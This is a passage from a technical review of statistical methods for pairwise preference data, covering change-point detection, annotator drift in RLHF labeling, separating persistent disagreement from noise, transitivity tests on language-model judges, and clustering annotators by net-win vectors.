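| Quarter 4 | 2.50 + 0.85 = 3.35 | 1.65 + 1.65 = 3.30 | 0.85 + 2.75 = 3.60 | 3.65 | 3.30 |

Each sum adds the cost of the last period to the lowest total for the quarters before it, which is already in an earlier row. This works because the cost of a period doesn't depend on how the rest of the year is divided. The lowest total for the full year is 3.30, with a last period of two quarters, so the method reports one change, at midyear.

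This procedure is called dynamic programming. It saves little work with three dates but a lot with many. For example, weekly candidate dates over a year allow about two quadrillion divisions, which use only 1,378 different intervals.

### When the dates are guaranteed

Lu and colleagues prove that the probability of finding exactly the true dates approaches 1 as data accumulate. The proof assumes that the true dates are among the candidates and that, in any interval, the grouping method recovers the correct groups with probability approaching 1. The penalty for a period must also be large compared with the random error in the lack of fit, and $\gamma_1$ must exceed $\gamma_2$. This last condition depends on the unit of time, because only the penalty for groups is multiplied by the period's length. The proof implicitly uses a unit no longer than the shortest gap between candidate dates.

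Correct grouping in every interval, including those that span a change, is a strong assumption. The theorem about grouping within one interval requires scores that vary smoothly. Lu and colleagues note that a limit on how fast scores change would be enough, but an overnight update breaks that condition too. For such cases, they suggest estimating scores separately on a grid of short intervals, and their simulations include sudden jumps.

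A missing candidate date can produce a false change. If the groups in the example changed in the middle of the second quarter, that quarter would need three groups. With the same penalties, the division with the lowest total, 3.45, would cut both before and after that quarter, and the method would report two changes where there was one.

### Results with known dates

Both simulations have ten items. In the easier one, the groups change twice, from three groups to two and then back to the original three. In the harder one, they change once, from two groups to three. The baseline groups the items separately in each interval between neighbouring candidate dates and reports a change wherever the groups differ from one interval to the next. The percentages are out of 500 runs.

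| Simulation | Comparisons per pair in each phase | Right number of changes | Too many | Too many, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes | 100 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 100.0% |
| Two changes | 200 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Two changes | 500 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| One change | 200 | 80.4% | 19.6% | 100.0% |
| One change | 500 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 99.6% |
| One change | 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 96.4% |

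Neither method ever found too few changes. The baseline fails because it counts a single misplaced item in a single gap as a change. This makes it easy to beat, though Lu and colleagues knew of no established method to compare with. Detection also needs a lot of data. Ten items form 45 pairs, so even the 80.4% result takes 9,000 comparisons in each phase.

Cross-validation chose the two penalties in these runs. Lu and colleagues also tried many fixed combinations, and the average number of changes in the harder simulation was between 1.66 and 1.94 for every combination with $\gamma_1$ above $\gamma_2$. The count is relatively stable, as they say, but at nearly twice the true number. They don't state how much data these extra runs used, so the results are difficult to reconcile with the table.

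### Five seasons of basketball

The real-data test used NBA regular seasons from 2014–15 to 2018–19. The candidate dates for a change were the breaks between seasons and each February's trade deadline, the last chance to exchange players that season. These nine dates allow 512 ways to divide the period. The method found two changes, at the trade deadline of the 2015–16 season and at the end of the 2016–17 season.

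In the first period, Golden State and San Antonio occupy the top two groups. In the second, they share the top group, while Memphis and Dallas drop to weaker groups. In the third, Atlanta, Cleveland and San Antonio leave the top groups, and Denver, Milwaukee and Philadelphia enter the top two.

The study shows that the method runs on real, uneven data and gives a result that a basketball fan would find plausible. It can't show that the dates are right, because nobody knows the true ones. It also isn't evidence that trades caused the first change, since the method could choose only trade deadlines and season breaks. Lu and colleagues report no test on games held back from the analysis. Comparing predictions for such games with and without the two changes would at least show whether dividing the data was useful.

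### Changes in scores

Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, look for dates on which the scores themselves jump. Their model has no groups and assumes that every score is constant within a period. They choose the periods by minimizing the lack of fit plus a penalty for each period, again with dynamic programming. A second pass then moves each date to the nearby position that fits best. A change can occur at any moment, so the analyst doesn't need to list candidate dates.

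Here the change dates come from fitting the model, and the two methods can disagree. For example, if every member of the top group improves by the same amount, the scores change but the groups do not. If a chatbot improves steadily all year, a model that holds scores constant between change dates has to approximate the improvement with a series of jumps, and some of those dates will not correspond to any particular event.

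The guarantee requires changes that are large and far apart. If any two items can be compared, the number of comparisons in the shortest period, multiplied by the squared size of the smallest change, must exceed a threshold that grows with the square of the number of items. The size of a change combines the shifts of all the items, so doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the comparisons needed if only one item shifts, and roughly doubles them if all shift by similar amounts. Lopsided contests make detection much harder because, with several changes, halving the smallest win probability multiplies the threshold by 16.

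In simulations with ten items and only 500 comparisons per period, Li and colleagues detected all three changes in all 100 runs. Their estimates of when the changes happened were off by about nine comparisons on average. The changes were drastic, such as reversing the whole ranking.

They also divided NBA seasons from 1980–81 to 2015–16 into eight periods. Chicago goes from the highest score in one period to the lowest in the next, and its estimated chance of beating San Antonio falls from 62% to 11%. The change comes in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired. Their last period runs from 2013 to 2016, whereas Lu and colleagues place a change in February 2016. The results are compatible because the studies define change differently and the data used for the eight periods end about two months after that date.

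Language-model data would need a version that uses item features. *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (2024) addresses this problem.

### Drift between rounds of annotation

Leaderboards compare the same chatbots month after month, much as sports leagues compare the same teams. Each round of annotation for training uses new prompts and responses, so there are no fixed items whose scores could change. However, the rule annotators use to label a pair of responses can change, for instance because the developer rewrites the instructions or hires different people. Even if the rule stays the same, the labels can look different because the responses have improved.

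Developers normally know when each of these events happened, so they can supply good candidate dates. Lu and colleagues point out that their procedure works with any method that forms groups within an interval. So in principle, developers could use it to look for dates when subgroups of annotators change.

As a model improves, its responses can become harder for annotators to tell apart. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using newer versions of the model as they became available. Annotators also rated how much better the preferred response was. As the model improved, a growing share of ratings fell into the lowest category, "negligibly better/unsure". Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the preferred response in 80.7% of pairs rated "significantly better" and in 54.7% of pairs in the lowest category. If 10% of all comparisons moved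 from the top category to the lowest, the reward model's accuracy would fall by 2.6 percentage points, even if annotators' tastes stayed the same.

This shift has no single date. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that, while collecting preferences about images and text, Meta updated the pool of models supplying responses every week. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows theoretically that a reward model's scores depend on which responses were compared in its training data, even when that data is unlimited. The scores would not depend on this if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but real preferences probably don't.

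The instructions given to annotators can also change. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's models for chatting with invented characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. During the project, the team changed the questions for annotators in response to user feedback, new features and observed failures, but kept two core questions about whether a response was a mistaken refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern or phrase. Annotators also ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and adding a question about images, for example, would not necessarily change that ranking.

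A reward model can do badly on a new batch even if annotators judge exactly as before, so low accuracy alone would not show that their rule had drifted. *Llama 2* warns that accuracy can fall quickly when a reward model has not seen responses from the latest version of the chat model. Even on test pairs from the same batches as its training data, Meta's helpfulness model reached only 63.2% accuracy.

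*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) handles drift without identifying when preferences changed. It modifies DPO so that a label's weight shrinks by a constant factor for each time step of age. With a factor of 0.95 per week, a label 13 weeks older than the newest counts about half as much. The method significantly outperformed ordinary DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not. However, the drift was artificial, created in some experiments by switching from one reward model to another partway through the dataset. The results therefore show that down-weighting older labels helps if people's preferences drift, but not whether they do drift.

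Old labels should get less weight if the instructions have changed, since they can be wrong, but if only the responses have changed, the labels are still correct and discounting them wastes data. The choice of training method may matter more in that case. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), GPT-4 labelled responses from a model before and after further training, so the judge stayed the same while the responses changed. The scores implied by a DPO-trained model were consistently less accurate than those of a separate reward model.

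A developer could separate the two causes by including the same set of comparisons in every round. The responses in that set never change, so a shift in its labels has to come from the annotators or their instructions. The set would need about 1,300 comparisons per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement with the original labels from 73% to 68%. That is a small addition to a collection the size of Meta's. If some annotators also return each round, the developer can tell whether individuals changed their minds or the workforce changed.

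## Telling lasting disagreement from noise

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and 60 choose A over B. A Bradley–Terry model turns this vote into a score gap of 0.41 in A's favour, but the vote has at least three possible explanations. All 100 annotators may be unsure and lean slightly toward A, each choosing it 60% of the time if asked repeatedly. They may instead be sure but disagree, with 60 always choosing A and 40 always choosing B. Or most may have no preference. If 20 prefer A and the other 80 click at random because the form requires an answer, A also gets about 60 votes.

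What to do depends on the explanation. If everyone leans toward A, training can favour A and treat the votes for B as noise. If annotators hold firm, opposing views, favouring A means giving 40% of them the response they would always reject. If most have no preference, A and B nearly form an item group, and rewriting the question or dropping the comparison may be better than collecting more votes.

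### What anonymous votes leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, define three quantities for a single comparison. Count a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. An annotator z may answer differently on different occasions, so let $m(z)$ be the average of z's answers and $a(z)$ the share of occasions on which z has no preference. Then, over all annotators,

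$$\mu = E[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = E[a(Z)]$$

The average preference $\mu$ is 0.2 for a 60/40 vote. Persistent disagreement, $\tau$, measures how much the annotators' own averages differ, rather than how much the labels vary. The share of non-answers, $\alpha$, covers ties, refusals and cases where the annotator can't compare the responses.

The model assumes that an annotator with no preference tosses a fair coin when the form forces a choice. The chance of a vote for A is then $(1+\mu)/2$, a formula that contains neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$. Anonymous labels therefore determine $\mu$, but they only limit the other two quantities to a region:

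$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

For a 60/40 vote, $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 0.8. It can't be higher because coin tosses add nothing to A's lead on average, so a 20-point lead needs at least 20% real preferences. The limit on $\tau$ follows from $m^2 \le |m| \le 1-a$. Averaging over annotators gives $E[m^2] \le 1-\alpha$, and subtracting $\mu^2$ from both sides gives $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$. For the 60/40 vote with no non-answers, $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. For a 90/10 vote, $\alpha$ is at most 0.2 and $\tau$ is at most 0.36.

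Saravanan and colleagues construct a population of annotators for every point in this region, so neither better analysis of the same labels nor more labels can shrink it. A rule that classifies anonymous votes as "unsure" or "split" will return "split" equally often whether annotators are all unsure or truly split, because the votes have the same distribution in both cases. If the rule detects 90% of true splits, it also reports a split 90% of the time when everyone is unsure. At least one of its two error rates is therefore always 50% or higher.

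### Asking the same annotator twice

Repeat labels can reveal persistent disagreement. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be two answers, each +1 or −1, that one annotator gives to the same comparison on separate occasions. For an annotator with average $m$, each answer has an expected value of $m$. If the two answers are otherwise independent, their product has an expected value of $m^2$. Averaging over annotators and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the covariance of the two answers:

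$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2) = E[m(Z)^2]-\mu^2 = \tau$$

This identity is easier to use in terms of disagreement rates. Two answers differ when their product is −1, which happens with probability $(1-E[Y_1Y_2])/2$. For two different annotators the expected product is $\mu^2$, and for one annotator asked twice it is $\mu^2+\tau$. Subtracting one rate from the other gives

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

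The table applies this to four populations that all produce a 60/40 vote.

| Population | $\alpha$ | $\tau$ | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 0 | 0.96 | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always prefer A, 80% never have a preference | 0.8 | 0.16 | 48% | 40% |
| Everyone prefers A 20% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0.8 | 0 | 48% | 48% |

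Annotators disagree with each other equally often in every row, so only the last column can separate noise from stable differences. InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other 27.4% of the time. If labelers who judged a comparison twice had also contradicted themselves 27.4% of the time, all the disagreement would have been noise. If they had never contradicted themselves, the average $\tau$ would have been 0.55.

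Repeat labels show that the tie between short and long answers in the earlier example is false, which the pooled win rates did not show. Two randomly chosen annotators would disagree about those answers 50% of the time, but each annotator would contradict themselves only 21% of the time. These rates give a $\tau$ of 0.58.

A few repeated answers can reveal a clear split. If five annotators each had the same 60% chance of choosing one answer and 40% chance of choosing the other, there would be only a 4% chance that none of them changed their answer when asked again. Weak disagreement takes many more repeats to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a $\tau$ of 0.16 at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 300 repeated answers to the same comparison, plus enough ordinary labels to estimate $\mu$ precisely. It is cheaper to spread the repeats over many comparisons that at least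 two annotators have judged. The identity holds for every comparison, so it also holds for the average, though the average doesn't show which comparisons divide people.

The derivation assumes that the two answers are independent once we know who gave them, but an annotator who remembers the first answer may repeat it. Suppose everyone is unsure, with a 60/40 lean toward A, but half of them remember and repeat their first answer. Self-contradictions fall from 48% to 24%, and the identity gives a $\tau$ of 0.48 when the true value is 0. Waiting several weeks before repeating a comparison reduces this problem, but an annotator whose opinion has changed in the meantime will look noisy. The fixed set of comparisons suggested earlier for detecting drift could supply repeats with little extra labeling, if some annotators return and see it again.

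### Letting annotators decline

As the table shows, repeat labels can't distinguish annotators who lean weakly toward A from annotators who usually have no preference, but a form with a "no preference" button can. The share of people who press it estimates $\alpha$, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B estimates $\mu$. Where everyone picks A 60% of the time, the votes stay at 60% for A and 40% for B, and nobody presses the button. In the two populations with an $\alpha$ of 0.8, 20% choose A, nobody chooses B, and 80% press the button.

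The button gives less information about $\tau$. If 80% decline, $\tau$ is at most 0.16, but if nobody declines, it can still lie anywhere between 0 and 0.96. To estimate all three quantities, an analyst therefore needs both repeats and the button. Offering the button on both occasions also shows whether the same people decline each time, which would distinguish a population in which 80% never have a preference from one in which everybody lacks a preference 80% of the time.

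"Equally good" and "I can't compare these" have different consequences for grouping items, but when they share a button, the data give only their combined total. The lowest rating in Meta's Llama 2 data, "negligibly better/unsure", has this problem. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons would recover the share of each answer. Their model assumes that a button reveals existing indifference, but some annotators may press it to save effort.

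Forced choices can be worse than the fair-coin assumption suggests. If undecided annotators choose A with probability $\lambda$, the average vote is no longer $\mu$ but

$$\mu + (2\lambda-1)\,\alpha$$

Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B and 40% have no preference, but three quarters of the undecided pick A because it is longer. A gets 60% of the votes even though real preferences are evenly split. A developer who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't determine even $\mu$ from anonymous votes. Showing the responses in random order cancels a bias toward the left-hand response, but not a bias toward longer text. Repeat labels don't solve this either, because an annotator who always settles doubtful cases by length will look consistent.

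Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, generated with the constructions from their proofs. They simulated a simple policy that collects better feedback if $\alpha$ is above 0.15, personalizes if only $\tau$ is above 0.15, and otherwise averages the votes. The simulated comparisons had matching anonymous votes but required different actions. With anonymous labels alone, the policy chose the right action about as often as chance. With repeats, it detected persistent disagreement but did not distinguish non-answers from noise. With the option to decline, it did not distinguish persistent disagreement from noise. With both, it could choose all three actions correctly.

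These simulations used at most 64 repeat pairs per comparison. With 64 pairs and a close vote, $\tau$ has a standard error of about 0.12. The noisy comparisons had a true $\tau$ only 0.13 below the threshold, so some mistakes would remain. For one comparison with the same gap, the paper's formal guarantee at 95% confidence requires about 9,100 repeat pairs, 36,000 ordinary labels and 570 labels with the option to decline. This is a worst-case bound, and real requirements should be much lower. Simulations can't show how human annotators behave when they see a comparison again.

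A large $\tau$ also doesn't show why people differ. Annotators may have different values, or they may have read the instructions differently and stuck to their reading. Both cause persistent disagreement, but a developer would probably want to respect differences in values and clarify instructions that people read differently.

### What pooled comparisons recover

Anonymous labels still contain useful information. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, unlimited labels reveal how often A wins:

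$$\text{A's win rate against B} = \frac{f_{AB}}{f_{AB}+f_{BA}}$$

Here $f_{AB}$ is the share of the prompt's records in which A beats B, and $f_{BA}$ is the share in which B beats A. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call this the conditional preference distribution. It exists whether or not the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, and for the 60/40 vote it is 0.6 whichever explanation is correct.

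A Bradley–Terry model can represent these win rates only if the odds multiply. If A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, then A must beat C by 4 to 1. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the odds always multiply when the winning and losing responses in a record are independent draws, given the prompt. A response's score is then the logarithm of its frequency among winners divided by its frequency among losers. Independence fails badly when a developer makes the winning response by editing the losing one, and the researchers name this as a sign that the model may not fit.

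When the odds don't multiply, the fitted model approaches the Bradley–Terry win rates closest to the true ones as data is added, but some error remains because the model is wrong. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, with more weight on pairs that appear often. Pukdee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with up to 131,072 comparisons. The fitted scores approached their theoretical target whether or not the data followed the Bradley–Terry model. At the largest size, the predicted win rates were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points when the data didn't follow the model, compared with 2.8 when it did.

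The closest Bradley–Terry model can be very misleading. Suppose three equally large subgroups rank three items A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted model gives all three items the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. The items then look like an item group, although no annotator considers any two of them equal. Unlike the false tie between short and long answers, this one can be detected in the pooled data, because every predicted win rate differs from the observed rate by about 17 percentage points.

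### Testing for a single ordering

Checking whether the odds multiply would test only the Bradley–Terry model. A more general check uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A beats B, the condition is

$$p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},p_{BC})$$

Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the win probability depends only on the score gap and never falls as the gap grows. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. If A beat C only 60% of the time, that would violate the condition by 20 points, even though A still beats both other items and there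 is no cycle.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used this condition to test the choices of seven open-weight language models, which served as the annotators. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large public survey. Each task had 50 items, and each model compared all 1,225 pairs several times, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of presentation.

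The test first sorts the items by Borda count (their average win rate). It then takes every set of three items $i$, $j$ and $k$ in that order and computes the average shortfall:

$$D = \text{average of } \max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\,0\big)$$

Sampling noise makes D positive even when there is only one ordering, so Chawla and colleagues estimate how large D could be from noise alone. They fit a curve that predicts the win rate from the difference between two items' Borda counts. The curve can take any shape that never falls as the difference grows and gives 50% when the counts are equal, so they don't have to assume the Bradley–Terry formula or any other specific link between scores and win rates. They then use the curve to simulate 1,000 datasets, each with as many comparisons per pair as the real one. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets whose D is at least as large as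 the observed D.

They rejected a single ordering for nearly all combinations of language model and task. In one violation, the choices of GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, formed a cycle. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Pooling answers to different wordings could create such violations if each wording led to a different ordering. Chawla and colleagues therefore repeated the test for each of the eight combinations of wording and presentation order. The violations remained in every case they list. They report p-values below 0.01 in the text, but only 0.05 or lower in the table of results.

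The p-values don't show how widely the violations vary in size. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, the typical shortfall was 9.2 percentage points larger than the simulations predicted. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was only 0.02 percentage points larger. Both count as rejections, but a single ordering would describe Qwen's answers about cities almost perfectly.

The simulated comparison is also only approximate. The Borda count rises with the score, but equal gaps in Borda count don't always mean equal gaps in score. Among 50 items, a leader that always wins can have a Borda count only two percentage points above that of a runner-up that loses only to the leader. Two items in the middle of the ranking can be the same distance apart and beat each other about equally often, but the curve has to give both pairs the same win rate. Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for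 scores that lie close together, so their conclusion that no single ordering could explain the choices is somewhat stronger than the test supports, which matters most when the excess is small.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that there is a single ordering either. The pooled votes on short and long answers satisfy strong stochastic transitivity exactly, even though they come from two subgroups. The test also needs many comparisons of every pair, which are easy to get from language model annotators but rare in data from people. InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses couldn't reveal a violation unless several labelers ranked the same responses, because one labeler's ranking can never contain a cycle.

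### Other causes of intransitive choices

Chawla and colleagues propose that the violations come from a mixture of individually consistent orderings. They also fit such a mixture, and the results belong with the other evidence for subgroups. But violations alone don't imply a mixture, and they list two rival explanations.

Choices can form a cycle because annotators judge by several criteria. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever response is better on at least two of accuracy, brevity and tone. A is the most accurate, followed by B and C. B is the shortest, followed by C and A. C has the best tone, followed by A and B. The annotator will always choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. If all annotators use this rule, they never disagree with each other, so $\tau$ is zero for every pair and splitting them into subgroups would be a mistake.

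Correlated noise is the other explanation. The models the test rules out assume that errors in judging different items are unrelated, but errors about similar items are often correlated. Suppose A is a copy of B with one typo corrected, and C is written in a different style. Annotators choose A over B 99% of the time because nothing else distinguishes them. Against C, style matters more than a typo, so A wins 56% of the time and B wins 55%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 99% of the time, so these win rates violate it by 43 points, even though the whole group can sensibly be ranked A, B, C. Pukdee and colleagues also expect the Bradley–Terry model to fail on edited responses.

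The answers about cities and half-lives are another reason for caution. These questions have correct answers, so differing legitimate values can't explain the violations. Chawla and colleagues attribute them to persistent confusion about particular items, such as a city that a language model sometimes ranks near the top and sometimes near the bottom. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, the test rejected a single ordering on the Moral Machine, but the mixture fitted to the same choices put all its weight on one ordering.

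When labels are pooled, a mixture can be indistinguishable from correlated noise. In Condorcet's example, if each subgroup's first choice gets 3 points, its second 2 and its third 1, every item averages 2 points, and the subgroups can be described as correlated errors around that average. Both descriptions predict the same pooled votes, but they differ when the same person judges another pair. If each annotator's errors stay the same across answers, someone who chose A over B and B over C will also choose A over C. Errors drawn afresh for each answer don't produce this pattern.

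A language model complicates this check because it is a single annotator, which makes $\tau$ zero by definition. If it draws a new ordering for each answer, its answers are independent, and asking it the same question many times reveals only the average. For people, the check requires a record of who gave each label, but annotators don't have to judge the same pair twice.

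## Clustering annotators by their comparisons

If a dataset records who gave each label, an analyst can sort annotators into subgroups by how similarly they judge. The obvious measure of similarity is how often two annotators give the same text the same label. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by this measure on subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech.

This works only if annotators label the same things, and with comparisons they often don't. A list of 100 items has 4,950 pairs. If two annotators each compare 50 pairs chosen at random, they will have an average of 0.5 pairs in common, and about 60% of the time they will have none.

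However, the two annotators' labels also overlap when their comparisons share just one item. Of the 2,500 ways to pair a comparison from the first annotator with one from the second, about 99 have exactly one item in common. If the first annotator chose A over B and the second chose A over C, both favoured A. Each such pair is only weak evidence about whether their tastes are similar, but there are about 99 of them. Two annotators who follow the same ranking without error will both choose the shared item or both reject it in about 66 of the 99 pairs. Two with unrelated rankings will do so in about 50, give or take 5.

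### Net-win vectors

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, developed a clustering method that uses this overlap. For each annotator u and item i, they count

$$S_{u,i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\big(\text{times } u \text{ chose } i \;-\; \text{times } u \text{ rejected } i\big)$$

where m is the number of items. The resulting list of m numbers is the annotator's net-win vector. The table shows some examples with three items, leaving out the constant $1/\sqrt m$.

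| Annotator | Choices | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over B, A over C, B over C | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | A over B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | A over C | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | C over B, C over A, B over A | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Annotators 2 and 3 judged no pair in common, but their vectors point in similar directions because both chose A. Annotators 1 and 4 have opposite rankings and opposite vectors. Annotator 5's choices form a cycle, so every item has one win and one loss, and the vector is the same as that of an annotator who judged nothing.

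### Why counting net wins removes noise

The method works because it discards cycles. We could instead describe an annotator by a list of 4,950 numbers, one per pair, with +1 or −1 for the pairs they compared and 0 for the rest. Wu and colleagues show that taking net-win vectors amounts to projecting these lists onto a 99-dimensional subspace. Random error spreads over all 4,950 dimensions, so the projection keeps only 2% of the error's squared size.

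The projection keeps most of the real preference. When score gaps are small, the Bradley–Terry win rates are almost linear in the gaps, so a subgroup's average list lies almost entirely inside the subspace. Even when the gaps are so large that the higher-scoring item always wins, the projection keeps about two thirds of the average list's squared length.

Suppose the subgroups have unrelated rankings, and each annotator compares 50 of the 4,950 pairs without making mistakes. In the long lists, the averages of two subgroups are 1.0 apart, but a typical annotator is 7.0 away from their own subgroup's average because annotators compared different pairs. After the projection, the averages are 0.8 apart, and a typical annotator is 1.0 away from their own subgroup's average.

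A second projection reduces the noise further. If there are r subgroups, their average net-win vectors span at most r dimensions. The method puts the vectors in a table with one row per annotator and replaces it with its closest rank-r approximation, which keeps only the r directions that account for the most variation. With three subgroups, this would reduce the typical distance in the example from 1.0 to about 0.2 if the directions were exactly right, but in practice they are estimates, and estimating them well takes many annotators.

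The method then clusters the rows of the approximated table. For their proofs, Wu and colleagues pick an annotator at random, put everyone within a fixed distance of that annotator into the same cluster, and repeat with those who are left. In their experiments, they use K-means, which alternates between assigning each annotator to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its members.

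Finally, the method fits one Bradley–Terry model to each cluster by maximum likelihood, using a different random sample of comparisons than the one used to form the clusters. If both steps used the same sample, a chance run of choices that put an annotator in the wrong cluster would also distort that cluster's scores.

### How many comparisons the method needs

Let K be the number of annotators in each subgroup, n = rK the total number of annotators, and q the share of all pairs that each annotator compares. Wu and colleagues prove that if

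$$q\,K\,m^2 \;\ge\; 512\, r \,\max(m,n)\,\log m\,(\log n)^2$$

then, with high probability, the share of misplaced annotators in each subgroup is at most $1/\log n$. The left side is about twice the number of comparisons from one subgroup. Each subgroup therefore needs on the order of $r\max(m,n)$ comparisons, apart from the logarithms. If there are as many annotators as items, each annotator has to supply on the order of $r^2$.

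When there are only a few subgroups, no method could need far fewer comparisons. Estimating one subgroup's scores takes on the order of m comparisons even if its members are known, and an annotator who supplies no comparisons can't be assigned to a subgroup.

The constants make the theorem useless for planning a dataset. With 1,200 items and 1,200 annotators in two subgroups, it requires about 365,000 comparisons from each annotator, or about half of all possible pairs, and still allows 14% of annotators to be put in the wrong subgroup. With three or more subgroups, it requires more comparisons than there are pairs. The theorem is better read as describing how the required number of comparisons grows.

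Some annotators will end up in the wrong cluster, so Wu and colleagues also bound the effect on the fitted scores $\hat s$:

$$\frac{\lVert \hat s - s\rVert}{\lVert s\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{C(e^b+1)^2}{b\,e^b}\;\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\log m}{qKm}},\;\frac{\text{misplaced annotators}}{K}\right\}$$

b is the range of the scores and C is an unspecified constant. The square-root term is the ordinary sampling error, which would remain even if the clusters were perfect. The other term grows only in proportion to the number of misplaced annotators, counting both those wrongly included in a cluster and those wrongly left out.

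For example, the annotators who like short answers in the earlier table choose A over C 88% of the time. If 5% of their cluster belongs to the subgroup that likes long answers, the pooled rate falls to 84%, and the score gap fitted to this pair falls from 2 to 1.7. The gap shrinks more when the preference is stronger. A gap of 5 would fall to 2.8 if 5% of the cluster had the opposite preference. The order of the two items is still right in both cases. Wu and colleagues suspect that the bound grows rapidly with b because of their proof, but this example suggests that some of the growth has another cause.

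### Assumptions and simulations

The theorems assume that the analyst knows the number of subgroups, that all subgroups are the same size, and that every annotator is equally likely to compare any pair. They also assume that each subgroup's scores are drawn independently and uniformly from a range that is either at most 5 wide (a gap of 5 means a 99.3% win rate) or extremely wide.

The theorem assumes random scores, which probably makes the problem much easier than it is in practice, because two subgroups with independent scores order half of all pairs differently. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time, even with noise in their comparisons. Subgroups that both reject wrong answers and differ only over length will disagree on far fewer pairs than the theorem assumes.

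The assumption about pairs can also fail badly. If half the annotators saw only items 1 to 50 and the other half saw only items 51 to 100, the two groups' net-win vectors would have no nonzero entries in common. The method would then split annotators by which items they saw, regardless of their tastes. Developers often assign prompts to annotators in batches, so this could easily happen.

Wu and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. In their main simulation, 1,200 artificial annotators compared 1,200 items, and the researchers looked for the smallest number of comparisons per annotator that kept misplacements below 5%, averaged over 50 runs. K-means on the long lists of pairs never came close to recovering the subgroups at the sample sizes tested. It did recover them when applied to a low-rank approximation of the long lists, but this needed far more comparisons than K-means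 on net-win vectors. The full method, which computes net wins and then takes a low-rank approximation, needed the fewest. It did at least as well when the scores had a range of 10, a range the theorems don't cover.

Another simulation treated the number of subgroups as unknown. The true number was one, two, four or eight, and each of 120 annotators compared about 5% of the possible pairs of 120 items, or 357 pairs. Guessing too few subgroups gave large errors in the scores because some clusters mixed annotators with different rankings. Guessing slightly too many did little harm, but guessing far too many left small clusters with noisy scores.

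They suggest adding clusters one at a time and looking for the number at which the fitted scores change least from the previous number. However, the error drops when the right number is reached, so the scores must change a lot at that step. The smallest change should therefore come one step later, so it seems safer to choose the number just before the one with the smallest change.

### Clustering first or fitting everything together

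EM can also find the subgroups. It weights each annotator's labels by the probability that the annotator belongs to each subgroup. If the two subgroups are equally large, someone who has chosen A over C once has an 88% chance of belonging to the subgroup that likes short answers. After three such choices, the chance is 99.8%. Hard clustering ignores this difference and places each annotator fully in one cluster, even after a single label.

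On the other hand, EM can settle on a poor solution if it starts from bad guesses, and it has to refit every subgroup's model in each round, whereas clustering happens once. The two can be combined by using clusters based on net wins as EM's starting point.

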